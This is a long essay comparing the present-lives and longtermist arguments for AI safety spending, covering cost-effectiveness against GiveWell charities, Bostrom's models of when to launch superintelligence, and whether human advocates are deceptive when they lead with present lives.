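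GiveWell also faces diminishing returns. In 2023 GiveWell (2023) estimated that its average grant for saving lives cost about $5,000 a life, but its last one cost about $7,500. In 2025 it generally accepted grants half as cost-effective as its average. The funding announced in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) may raise the cost further by paying for many of the cheapest opportunities. At $7,500 a life, AI safety would be more cost-effective if reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points cost less than about $6.2 billion, instead of $3.7 billion. That change is small compared with a hundredfold disagreement about how much AI safety spending can achieve.

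### Lewis's estimate

Lewis reached a much less favourable figure than the stress test. He was answering people who thought that reducing existential risk "only matters" if it is good to create extra happy people. As far as he knew, nobody had worked out what reducing the risk was worth on a person-affecting view. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that would remove a hundredth of the risk for $1 billion a year. One year's spending would lower that year's risk from 0.01% to 0.0099%.

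His model gave a mean cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000. He called this a good buy because it compares well with what rich countries pay for extra health care. But he thought it was unlikely to be the best buy, and that people should be suspicious if it were. By the arithmetic above, a malaria charity saves a year of life for about $66, roughly 1/140 of his mean estimate.

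Dividing his $1 billion by the average number of years of life it saves, about 330,000, gives a lower cost of roughly $3,000 per year saved. His mean is higher, probably because it averages the costs, which gives heavy weight to cases where the money achieves very little. The $3,000 figure is more useful for a donor who wants to save as many years as possible, but malaria nets still save years at a much lower cost.

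With single values in place of the model's range of possibilities, Lewis's assumptions give a cost of about $132,000 per life saved, some 350 times the stress test's $375 for AI. A factor of ten comes from the risk, which is 1% in his estimate and 10% in the stress test. Nearly all the rest comes from the cost of removing a hundredth of that risk, which is $100 billion over a century in Lewis's estimate and $3 billion in the stress test. Neither estimate includes future people, so the disagreement is entirely about facts.

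Lewis wrote that his numbers were conservative by longtermist standards. If the risk were 10% and fell within the next twenty years, the yearly risk would be fifty times what he assumed. His $3,000 figure would fall to about $60, slightly better than the malaria charity, but his $9,200 figure would fall only to $184. An advocate who thinks the risk is high and near can therefore use Lewis's method and get a result close to GiveWell's.

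His calculation also leaves out smaller disasters. One reader thought that efforts to stop an extinction-level disease would also prevent attacks that killed, say, 100 million people, which might make the work ten times as valuable. Vaccine research has obvious benefits of this kind. A reader of the stress test was less confident that this applies to AI. A safety method that only matters when an AI can kill everyone wouldn't save many lives in smaller accidents.

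### What a government should pay

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations "do not matter at all". They use the same cost-benefit analysis that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They define a catastrophe as any disaster that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package of measures against catastrophes caused by nuclear war, pandemics and AI.

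They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of such a disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. They support the second number by arguing that the measures would plausibly save at least one in a thousand worlds like ours. Since 5 billion is at least five-ninths of everyone alive, a 0.1-point cut in the risk would save about 181,500 of the 330 million Americans on average.

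American agencies also put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would pay $7 million in total to prevent one expected death. The Department of Transportation's lowest figure is $7 million, which values 181,500 lives at $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end of the decade. That leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

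About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion. The authors think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, and on less cautious assumptions they find that the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

The package compares much less favorably with GiveWell's charities. Cutting the risk of a disaster that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves an expected 5 million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. With the authors' preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the cost falls to $16,000 per life, still more than three times what GiveWell's charities need. Americans will pay at least $7 million to save one of their own, while $4,500 can save a child abroad, so a measure can be well worth its cost to a government even if a donor could save more lives by giving elsewhere.

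The AI part of the package may be more cost-effective than the whole. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance but don't estimate the effect of that part separately. The $10 billion would match GiveWell's cost per life saved if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.027 percentage points, which is about 1/370 of the risk from AI on Ord's estimate.

They think longtermists should accept the limits of this kind of analysis when advising governments, because most citizens wouldn't accept extreme sacrifices for the far future. An advocate who follows this advice can sincerely make the present-people case to a legislature, but might need another argument to persuade a donor who is about to give to GiveWell.

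### Doubts about the numbers

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that longtermists have overestimated the value of reducing existential risk because of three common errors. He argues that correcting them lowers this value substantially, perhaps by enough to threaten the moral case for reducing the risk. The first error is to imagine lowering the risk across the whole future, when people today mainly affect the risk in their own time. The second is to forget that humanity might survive one danger and then die of another. The third is to assume that future populations will be enormous.

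A simple model shows why a high estimate of risk can weaken the far-future case. Suppose humanity faces the same chance of extinction every century, and each century it survives is equally valuable. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth a tenth of one century, however high the risk is. A higher estimate makes the present danger more urgent but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel. Longtermists can avoid this result by arguing that the danger will soon fall to a permanently low level, but then they have to defend that prediction.

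In the present-people case, by contrast, cutting a 1% risk by a tenth saves 8.2 million living people on average, and cutting a 10% risk by a tenth saves 82 million. So Thorstad's argument mostly damages the far-future case, and an advocate who accepted all of it would have more reason to rely on present lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) disputes Thorstad's paper but starts from the same far-future premise, that something like 10<sup>52</sup> people might live good lives.

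Doubts about the probability of extinction weaken the case based on present lives more. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* raises these doubts about the forecasts AI safety advocates use. It accepts that clear evidence of an extinction risk might arrive too late to help, but argues that governments also have to set priorities, and notes that they don't spend much on stopping an alien invasion.

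The estimates of what money can achieve are probably even less reliable. One of the stress test's inputs was a proposal to pay between $100 million and $1 billion for each 0.01-point reduction in existential risk. A reader objected that this was what somebody was willing to pay, which doesn't show that anyone was offering the reduction at that price. The person who made the proposal replied that GiveWell's analyses had taken years of work, whereas many of his own guesses came from "an afternoon of relatively clear thinking".

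### How high the risk has to be

The cost of saving a living person depends on the risk and the price of reducing it. The table uses the formula with 8.2 billion people, on the assumption that all of them would live until the disaster and die in it.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | $1 billion removes a hundredth of it | $10 billion removes a hundredth of it | $100 billion removes a hundredth of it |
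|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $12,200 a life | $122,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1% | $1,220 | $12,200 | $122,000 |
| 10% | $122 | $1,220 | $12,200 |

Present lives justify some action on AI even if the risk is fairly low. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious figures for the value and timing of the benefit, $10 billion of American spending would pay for itself if it reduced a 0.09% risk of extinction within the decade by a hundredth. Someone could think Nanda's estimate is more than a hundred times too high and still want Congress to spend the money.

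Present lives alone justify ranking AI above malaria only for people who have higher estimates of the risk or more confidence that the work reduces it. If $10 billion removes a hundredth of the risk, the risk has to be at least about 2.7% for AI to rank higher, or nearly 6% if the donor counts years of life. Nanda's estimate of 10–20% is above both thresholds. An advocate who shares that estimate and accepts that $10 billion would achieve this much can honestly say that AI would come before malaria even if no one else were ever born. To put AI first among all causes, the advocate would also have to show that it is a better use of money than preventing pandemics, nuclear war and the suffering of farm animals, and nobody has shown that with much confidence.

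How much good the next dollar does depends on which grants are still unfunded. A donor might accept a 10% risk but think, as Muehlhauser did in 2022, that the available grants would do much less than the optimists hoped. If removing a hundredth of the risk would take another $100 billion, she would save more living people by giving her next $4,500 to GiveWell.

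## Where the two reasons recommend different choices

An advocate's real motive would matter little if concern for living people and concern for future people always led to the same choice. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Alexander thought they nearly always did. As an exception, he imagined someone who could either lift 1 billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only living people. A longtermist would remove the risk of war. Alexander doubted that anyone would ever face this choice.

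He didn't discuss how soon superintelligent AI should arrive. The two reasons can support dates decades apart, and anyone who campaigns for a pause has to take a position on the timing.

### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. That is some 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a safe superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay is worth its cost to people now alive only if it lowers the chance of extinction by about the same amount. More exactly:

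fall in risk that justifies a year's delay = share of people who die in a year × chance that AI would have saved them

Suppose that launching the AI today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that a safe AI would prevent all deaths from other causes. Someone who dies during a year's delay would then have had an 80% chance of being saved, so the delay has to lower the risk by 0.6 percentage points. If a safe AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, 0.06 points is enough. The formula also treats the death of an 85-year-old as equal to the death of a child. That makes sense if AI could make old people young again, but much less sense if it could only cure the illness they had that year.

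If future people count, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify a delay. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that every second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses more than 10 trillion potential human lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the lives they could support, while extinction loses all of them. He concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. Someone who counts only the living needs a reduction millions of times as large to justify the same delay.

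Bostrom pointed out this difference. He wrote that if nobody now alive would live to see the galaxies settled, extinction would cost each of the world's 6 billion people about 40 years. He put this "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outrank everything else. But he thought it unreasonable to assign less than about a 1% chance to a breakthrough that would let living people survive that long. Someone who cared only about people alive now should therefore want technology to advance quickly, and would have to weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. A total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, likewise notes that the person-affecting perspective "favors speed".

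### Bostrom's 2026 model

In 2026 Bostrom worked out what this view implies for AI. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the risk of extinction is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 42 years. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold drops to 33%.

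His next model lets people wait while safety work lowers the risk. The best wait, in years, is:

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today, and r is the yearly rate at which that risk falls. The yearly death rate is m₀ before superintelligence and m₁ after it. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5%, to match a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, and m₁ at 0.07%. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help.

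| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 1% of its level | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| By 10% of its level | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years |
| By 50% of its level | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

A longtermist would wait much longer in nearly all of these cases. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a hundredth of its level each year, the first year of delay lowers it by half a percentage point. Bostrom's 2003 arithmetic would justify a delay of 5 million years for that reduction, but his 2026 model would not justify even one year.

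The 2026 model, however, overstates the harm of short delays. Its death rate of 2.5% is more than three times the true figure of 0.75%, because it assumes that people die at a constant rate, when most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. In the example of the 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the first year of waiting lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. That is about equal to the loss from deaths that year at Bostrom's death rate, but more than three times the loss at the true rate. With 0.75% in the formula, the best wait grows from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because today's population would age as it waited and die faster each year, but the best wait is still several years.

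Bostrom also tries assumptions that make people more cautious. If they value each year of life 3% less than the year before it, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. With a 50% risk that falls by only a hundredth of its level each year, the best choice changes from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. The hope of a better life after AI favors launching sooner. If that life would be twice as good as the present one, the best choice at a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year is again to launch now, even with the 3% discount.

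In a later version, researchers learn fastest just after building a superintelligence but before releasing it, because they can then test the real system. The best plan is often to build it quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that old, sick or poor people should generally want an earlier launch than young and comfortable people. He also warns that a pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into military programmes or turning into a permanent ban. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

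### The replies to Bostrom

Several critics thought Bostrom had left out much of what living people care about. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of healthy years omits both. Bostrom replied that he had considered love of family. He argued that people love their parents as well as their children, and parents would benefit from an earlier launch, so the two effects might roughly cancel. He agreed that a wish for the world to continue needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

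Another reader calculated how much a small concern for future generations would change the results, using Bostrom's own death rate and a 20% extinction risk that falls by a tenth each year. Launching after 8 months gives living people the highest life expectancy, about 1,120 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone who might come later, they could wait 11 years and still expect about 1,008. By Bostrom's formula, the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The same concession delayed every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least 4 years. Wanting a long delay therefore requires caring somewhat about people who don't exist yet, but not strong longtermism.

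Habryka was much harsher. He compared the paper's person-affecting view to that of someone who would kill any number of people to avoid dying, and said earlier generations who followed it would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. He also claimed that voters and governments put "enormous weight" on people not yet conceived, for example in their plans for nuclear waste. Bostrom answered that governments act more as if they care about their present citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live, and pointed out that much less is spent on such plans than on amenities for the current population. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations than about the living, but still thought their concern was strong. Even modest concern for future generations is enough for the reader's calculation.

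Habryka's complaint about the wording is stronger. Bostrom concludes that the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence is surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, but he doesn't add that this holds only if future people don't count. Surgery also differs from developing superintelligence in that it risks only the patient's life.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom himself of a motte-and-bailey. On his reading, Bostrom argues for rushing towards superintelligence but can say, if challenged, that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause". He also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

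Bostrom stated the limit before anyone challenged him, putting "Existing People" in the paper's title and the restriction in its abstract. In the LessWrong discussion, he said he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complex view. But Kulveit predicted that others would repeat the paper's slogans without the assumptions, and Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. A politician who heard only that superintelligence is like necessary surgery would not know that the argument considers only existing people.

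### Who would want faster AI

In his 2022 reply to Alexander, MacAskill pointed out that an appeal to present lives might persuade people to speed AI up. He imagined someone who isn't a longtermist and learns how powerful AI could be. This person sees that a safe AI might give people now alive "a digital immortality of bliss", thinks the danger is small by comparison, and becomes an "AI-accelerationist". MacAskill said this view was already common in Silicon Valley.

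*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* similarly defends acceleration by its effects on people alive today, arguing that nobody can reliably predict the long-term effects of speeding AI up or slowing it down. Someone who cares a great deal about future people could accept this argument if they think we have no idea how to help them. The essay traces the opposing view to *Astronomical Waste*.

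MacAskill's prediction depends on the person thinking the risk is small. A programmer who believes that AI has a 50% chance of killing her, and that a few more years of research would halve that chance, has no reason to become an accelerationist. The delay would expose her to the ordinary risk of death for those years, but it would raise her chance of surviving AI by 25 percentage points. The prediction is a better guide to what she might do if she later came to think the risk was 2%.

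Progress in safety might also lead selfish developers to launch dangerous AI sooner. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) warns that people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be best for humanity, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a developer would refuse to launch an AI with a 60% chance of killing him but would accept a 40% chance. A discovery that lowers the risk to 40% could then persuade him to launch. He might be better off by his own standards, but someone who cared about the whole future would have preferred him to keep waiting.

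In a 2025 forum exchange, a participant was puzzled by Habryka's claim that it matters a great deal whether extinction is much worse than 8 billion deaths. Habryka thought extinction so likely that even 8 billion deaths seemed to the participant to outweigh any medical benefit from AI. Habryka replied that he put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone well above 50%, but that if only people now alive counted, the priority would be to make them immortal, and building AI was probably the best way to do it. Most of them would die of old age if that took another 50 years. If he counted only present people, he would probably still want to slow AI down somewhat, but he would argue for it less forcefully and would oppose some of the measures he now supports.

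Habryka also attacked the rule that a year's delay must lower the risk by at least one percentage point. He argued that if people kept accepting a 1% chance of extinction every year to get AI sooner, humanity would probably die out within a century. (The chance would be about 63%.) The other side replied that people would not have to repeat the gamble, because few such choices would remain once superintelligence had arrived safely. That seems right, and it makes the rule less reckless than Habryka suggested.

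The same participant thought that concern for living people could support a delay of about ten years before anyone built AI far beyond human ability. Less powerful AI might meanwhile help to prevent some deaths, so fewer people would die during the wait. The participant thought this concern also justified large increases in safety spending, but saw only about a 7% chance that the world would do as much as even this view justified. Someone who cared only about the living and someone who cared about the far future could therefore campaign together for years. They would disagree about the much longer pauses that Yudkowsky's institute discusses.

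A third contributor pointed out that "people alive now" is an awkward group to single out. If AI killed everyone in 2035, the victims would include children born after 2025, and few people think their deaths would matter less because they hadn't been born when the argument took place. Counting these children makes safety more valuable, but it doesn't require counting the trillions who might have lived after 2035. An advocate who mentions her future grandchildren may mean only that she doesn't want them to be born and then killed.

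### Values, digital minds and refuges

The two reasons can also lead to different choices once AI seems safe. MacAskill believes a large share of the future's expected value could be lost if people used a safe AI to lock in poor values. Living people have a strong interest in not spending their lives under a dictator, but they have much less at stake in whether the values that prevail in the year 5000 are excellent or merely tolerable. A longtermist might spend a fortune to secure the excellent ones.

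Work on the welfare of digital minds also belongs mostly to the far-future case, as long as few or no such minds exist. If companies are already running AI systems that can suffer, someone who cares only about existing beings has a reason to help them. Otherwise the work is for minds that may never exist. It could still interest someone who simply dislikes cruelty, so a small grant for research on AI sentience would be weak evidence of the donor's view of the far future.

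The contrast is clearer with a refuge for a few survivors. A hypothetical bunker costs $1 billion, holds 1,000 people, and has a 1% chance of saving them from an engineered virus that kills everyone else. It would save ten living people on average, at $100 million each, whereas GiveWell's charities can save a life for about $4,500. But if the survivors rebuilt civilisation and 100 trillion people followed, the bunker would be worth 1 trillion lives on average. Hardly anyone concerned only with the present population would build it, unless they expected a place inside. It would also be little use against a superintelligence that hunted down survivors, so a longtermist who thinks AI is the main danger may have no interest in bunkers.

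### What a choice reveals about a motive

Support for an AI pause is weak evidence that an advocate is really thinking of the far future, unless critics also know how dangerous the advocate thinks AI is. Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 99% and falls by a hundredth of its level each year, people who care only about their own survival should wait more than 35 years before launching AI. If the risk never falls, they should never launch it. Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore support a very long ban purely for the sake of people now alive, whatever they hope for the far future.

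The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 reveals even less. At most about 0.38% of the living would die because of the delay, so someone who put the risk at 10% could support the pause for the sake of the living if it removed about a twenty-sixth of that risk. The institute's 2025 statement is more informative because it calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Depending on how safe it must be, this could mean waiting well past the point when a launch would be best for the living. But the statement doesn't give a numerical threshold for safety, and its signatories may have had very different ones in mind.

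A better test is to ask an advocate what she would do if the danger were small. Suppose the risk had fallen to 2%, and another year of research would lower it to 1.8%. If AI could prevent nearly all deaths, living people would lose more than three times as much from the year's delay as they gained. Someone who cared only about the survival of people alive today should then want to launch, while a longtermist should want to wait.

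An advocate who says she would wait may still not be a longtermist. She may doubt that AI would do much for medicine, and if it would prevent fewer than a quarter of deaths, waiting is better for living people too. She may think, like Häggström, that nobody has the right to impose even a 2% risk on people who haven't agreed to it. Or she may fear that a safe AI would let a few powerful people dominate everyone else. An interviewer would have to ask about all of these reasons before concluding that she was thinking of the far future.

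Changes in an advocate's position over time would also be useful evidence. Suppose she lowers her estimate of the risk from 50% to 2%, still expects AI to cure most diseases, and keeps demanding a pause of the same length. Her fear of mass death can no longer explain the demand. If she drops the demand instead, her stated reason was probably the real one. This test requires dated statements from one person, because a movement's position can shift when its membership changes, even if no individual changes their mind.

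An advocate's attitude to research on ageing is another clue to her motives. Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that progress in longevity medicine would let people wait longer for superintelligence, because fewer of them would die in the meantime. An advocate of a 30-year pause who cares mainly about the living therefore has a strong reason to want such research, though she may reasonably leave the funding to others. If she is indifferent to whether anyone now alive survives the pause, she is probably not trying to protect present lives.

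Some people say which reason guides their choice. Habryka's preferred policies depend partly on concern for future people, while Vanessa, the AI safety researcher, isn't a longtermist. Both support work against the same danger, so a critic who looked only at that work could not have told their reasons apart.

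## Whether leading with present lives is deceptive

An advocate may have two reasons for reducing the danger from AI but mention only one in public. When Barnes complained about the renamings of 2023, he called it "probably bad to sell people on doing something for reason X" when you want them to do it for Y and aren't open about that.

On a loose reading of the principle, anyone whose own reason differs from the one he gives does wrong. But a shopkeeper who cites the rain when he recommends an umbrella deceives nobody, because every customer knows that he mostly wants the money. The principle therefore depends mostly on its condition about openness. A mother who hears that AI might kill her children knows much less about the speaker, and would hardly guess that he is also thinking about digital minds in the year 5000.

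Zabel was similarly uneasy about recruiting through effective altruism. Although she thought the arguments were correct, she expected "with relatively high confidence" to know where they would lead the recruits. A maths teacher also knows where a proof will end, but his students are aware of that. A recruiter is less open than the teacher if he invites a student to work out how to do the most good when he already expects the answer to be AI.

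Zabel thought "existential risk reduction" was a more transparent label than "effective altruism" and would disappoint fewer recruits. Barnes feared that dropping the word "longtermism" would hide people's motives. Both can be right, because a newcomer who hears a label that names the danger learns what she will work on but not why the recruiter wants her to.

### Lying, misleading, withholding and choosing

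Someone lies when he says something he believes is false. A fundraiser who thinks the chance of AI killing everyone is 1% but tells donors it is 20% is lying, however good his cause.

A person can also mislead without saying anything false. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman 2008) repeats a story about St Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He answered, "Not far away," and rowed past them. The fundraiser with the two viruses misleads his donor in much the same way if he knows she will assume he works on the more likely virus and lets her think so.

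People constantly withhold information, including some of their reasons for what they do. A woman who cycles to work for her health and to save money may mention only the money to a colleague who is in debt. The dispute about AI safety advocates is over when giving only some of one's reasons becomes misleading.

Schwartzman imagines three judges who agree on the outcome of a case. One of them sees two legal reasons for it and thinks each is sufficient on its own. He prefers the reason that would extend the law in a direction he likes, but his colleagues think it is wrong, so he bases the court's opinion on the other reason and doesn't mention the one he prefers. Schwartzman calls him sincere because he believes the reason he gives and believes it is sufficient. The judge is also candid if candour means saying enough to avoid misleading people, though not if it means disclosing everything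 relevant, which Schwartzman thinks judges have no duty to do.

An advocate who cares about both present and future people, and thinks concern for either is reason enough, is in much the same position as this judge. But some advocates would break another of Schwartzman's rules, that a judge may offer as his own only those reasons he believes sufficient, since otherwise he could hide his real reason among many others. If a colleague's draft includes a reason he rejects, he must ask for a revision or write separately. By that standard, a longtermist could sign the one-sentence statement on extinction, but she could sign a letter demanding a pause because of job losses only if she thought job losses were enough to justify one. This is stricter than ordinary practice, since people often act on several reasons that are sufficient only in combination. A campaigner who sincerely says that jobs are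 one reason among several isn't misleading anyone.

Schwartzman derives the judge's duty largely from courts' power to coerce people. Campaigners have no such power, though they often ask governments to use theirs. His other argument, that the public can't test reasoning nobody has stated, applies to them more directly. If campaigners choose a policy because of calculations about the far future but speak only about people alive today, critics will direct their effort at an argument that didn't determine the choice.

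### Arguing from other people's premises

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, the philosopher John Rawls (1997) argued that citizens of a free society would always disagree about religion and philosophy. He therefore wanted judges, officials and candidates to justify their positions on fundamental political questions with reasons that others could reasonably accept as free and equal citizens. Many reasonable people doubt that it is good to create extra happy people, but hardly anyone doubts that it is good to stay alive. On Rawls's account, a longtermist politician has a respectable motive for leading with present lives, since everyone can accept that reason. But Rawls also required speakers to believe sincerely that the reasons they give are sufficient.

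Rawls allowed people to argue from premises they don't hold, a practice he called conjecture. For example, someone without religious beliefs might try to show a believer that their faith supports religious toleration. Rawls said that conjecture must be "sincere and not manipulative", so the speaker has to explain his intentions and say that he doesn't assert the premises. Schwartzman later answered the objection that such arguments are insincere.

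A longtermist could use conjecture with someone who holds a person-affecting view. He might tell her that he thinks future people matter enormously, that he knows she disagrees, and that AI is frightening on her view too. If he left out the first two points, the argument would be just as good, but he would no longer meet Rawls's condition.

Rawls did not apply these rules to the media or civil society, so they don't cover a television advertisement or a post on LessWrong. But he saw a benefit in people volunteering their deeper beliefs. He thought that if the two sides in a dispute over public money for church schools came to doubt each other's loyalty to the constitution, both would be wise to explain how their religious or secular views support the values they share. Longtermists are in a similar position, since critics doubt that they care much about people now alive. A longtermist who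 explains how his view leads him to protect the living at least gives critics reasoning they can check.

Silence can also manipulate people when the speaker knows that a supporter has the facts wrong. In *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism*, Billingham imagines that Betty supports a law because of information that Alf knows is false. If Alf also supports the law, and knows it can't be justified to her on the true facts, he is manipulating her. Similarly, a volunteer might join an AI campaign because she thinks all experts expect extinction by 2030. If a campaigner knows that they don't, and that she would have no reason to help if she knew this too, he is manipulating her by staying silent, whatever his own view of future generations.

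Billingham adapts this sincerity requirement from the philosopher Jonathan Quong, who holds that a citizen should support a law only if he reasonably believes that others are justified in supporting it too. Quong concludes that two people can't sincerely back a law for separate religious or philosophical reasons, because each thinks the other's reason is false. Billingham disagrees, arguing that Deborah, who doesn't accept the authority of the Torah, can still see that Charles's faith gives him a reason not to eat pork.

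A longtermist and a frightened parent usually agree on more than Deborah and Charles do. The longtermist agrees that the parent's death would be terrible, and the two disagree only about what else is at stake. So they could campaign together even under Quong's stricter rule, if the longtermist thinks the parent's reason is good enough to justify the law they both want.

### Esoteric morality

Some moral theories seem to recommend concealment. Classical utilitarians judge every act by its consequences, including the act of telling people what one believes. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, accepted that it could be right to do or privately recommend something that it would be wrong to advocate openly. Philosophers call such a view "esoteric". Bernard Williams mocked it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors, because it suited an elite that ruled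 by principles it did not disclose to its subjects. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in a 2010 article, *Secrecy in Consequentialism*.

Critics have a more general reason for suspicion than any single quotation. If 100 trillion lives are at stake, a strict utilitarian who expected to save them by deceiving a few million voters would have a very strong reason to do so. His denial would also be less credible, because he would say the same thing if he were deceiving them. But many longtermists aren't strict utilitarians, and utilitarianism recommends deception only if it works.

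The philosopher Jeff Sebo (2023) asks in *Esoteric Altruism* whether effective altruism has this problem. He treats effective altruism as a practical project, not a moral theory. A moral theory can be true even if nobody should believe it. Sebo says utilitarians tend to accept this, and would agree to burn every book by Sidgwick if that produced the best results. Effective altruists can't easily accept that nobody should believe in effective altruism, because a practical project is meant for people to use.

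Sebo thinks a project can be esoteric in three ways. Its members may pursue their aim so indirectly that the aim disappears from view, like a club that looks at planets through telescopes and calls itself the string theory club. They may have to deceive outsiders systematically, for instance because most people would apply their ideas badly. Or they may have to deceive themselves.

His hypothesis, which he says he does not fully defend, is that effective altruism is partly esoteric in all three ways and that this is "not particularly problematic". He says that it requires "moderate deception", but his examples are milder than that phrase suggests. He thinks researchers should sometimes conceal information about AI or biological weapons that would endanger the public, and effective altruists should be careful about how they promote ideas that people could misuse. One such idea is longtermism,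 which someone might use to excuse definite harm to people now for a possible benefit to far more future beings. He suggests promoting it only with proper context, such as the importance of respecting rights.

A thirty-second advertisement has no room for that context, so on Sebo's advice it should probably leave longtermism out. An advertiser who thinks longtermism is unpopular would also leave it out, to protect the campaign. Viewers can't tell whether it was omitted for that reason or for Sebo's, which is to protect the public from misuse of the idea.

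Sebo's case against systematic deception is also mostly practical. He notes that many people think deception is wrong in itself, but he relies on the practical problems it creates for conspirators, who risk exposure, must work to keep the secret, and can't recruit openly. These are good reasons for a large movement that debates on a public forum not to deceive, but they would be much weaker for three people confident of keeping a secret.

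### Four questions

Four questions help to show whether a speaker who gives only one reason is being deceptive:

1. Does the speaker believe the stated reason?
2. Would that reason be enough to justify what he is asking for?
3. Would the listener decide differently if she learned his other reason?
4. Can she easily find the other reason?

Whether present lives are a sufficient reason depends on what the advocate is asking for. Suppose a longtermist puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 0.5%, and thinks $10 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. The money would save 410,000 living people on average, at about $24,400 each. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures for the United States, that would be well worth it to a government if the danger fell within the decade, so he can honestly cite present lives to a senator. But he can't honestly use them to persuade a donor to move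 $4,500 from malaria nets to AI safety, because by his own estimate her gift would save one child through GiveWell's charities and only 0.18 of a living person through AI safety work.

A listener might change her mind for reasons that have little to do with the request. Some people would refuse to give to a malaria charity if they learned that its director was Catholic, though the nets would be the same. The director has no duty to announce his religion. But when a fundraiser works on the less likely virus because he counts future people, his undisclosed reason affects what the listener's money pays for. She then needs to know that reason, or at least how he will use the money.

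It helps if the audience can find the speaker's other reason, but that doesn't excuse a false impression the speaker created on purpose. If a man selling a house tells the buyer that the walls are dry, mentioning the damp on page 40 of a document doesn't make him honest about it. If he has said nothing misleading, a clear notice on page 1 may be enough.

| Speaker | Believes the stated reason? | Is it enough? | Would the listener decide differently? | Can she find the other reason? |
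|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who isn't a longtermist | Yes | Yes | No, because there is no other reason | Doesn't apply |
| Longtermist who thinks either reason is enough | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, for a long commitment | Depends on what he has published |
| Longtermist who thinks present lives aren't enough | Yes | No | Probably | Depends on what he has published |
| Fund with a new name and old criteria | Usually | For some grants | Some donors would | Only if the fund publishes its criteria |
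| Campaign on a present harm as a means to something else | Usually | Sometimes | Some supporters would | Often, if she looks |

### Five cases

Vanessa, the AI safety researcher who isn't a longtermist, is the easiest case. Barnes asked her whether someone who gave no credence to longtermism would do more good by donating to reduce catastrophic risks than by helping animals or the global poor. She said yes. Barnes guessed the opposite, so she could be mistaken, but that would not make her deceptive. Ian David Moss similarly wrote that rough calculations at the Effective Institutions Project had found catastrophic risks hard to beat even over ten years, though the calculations did not yet include animals.

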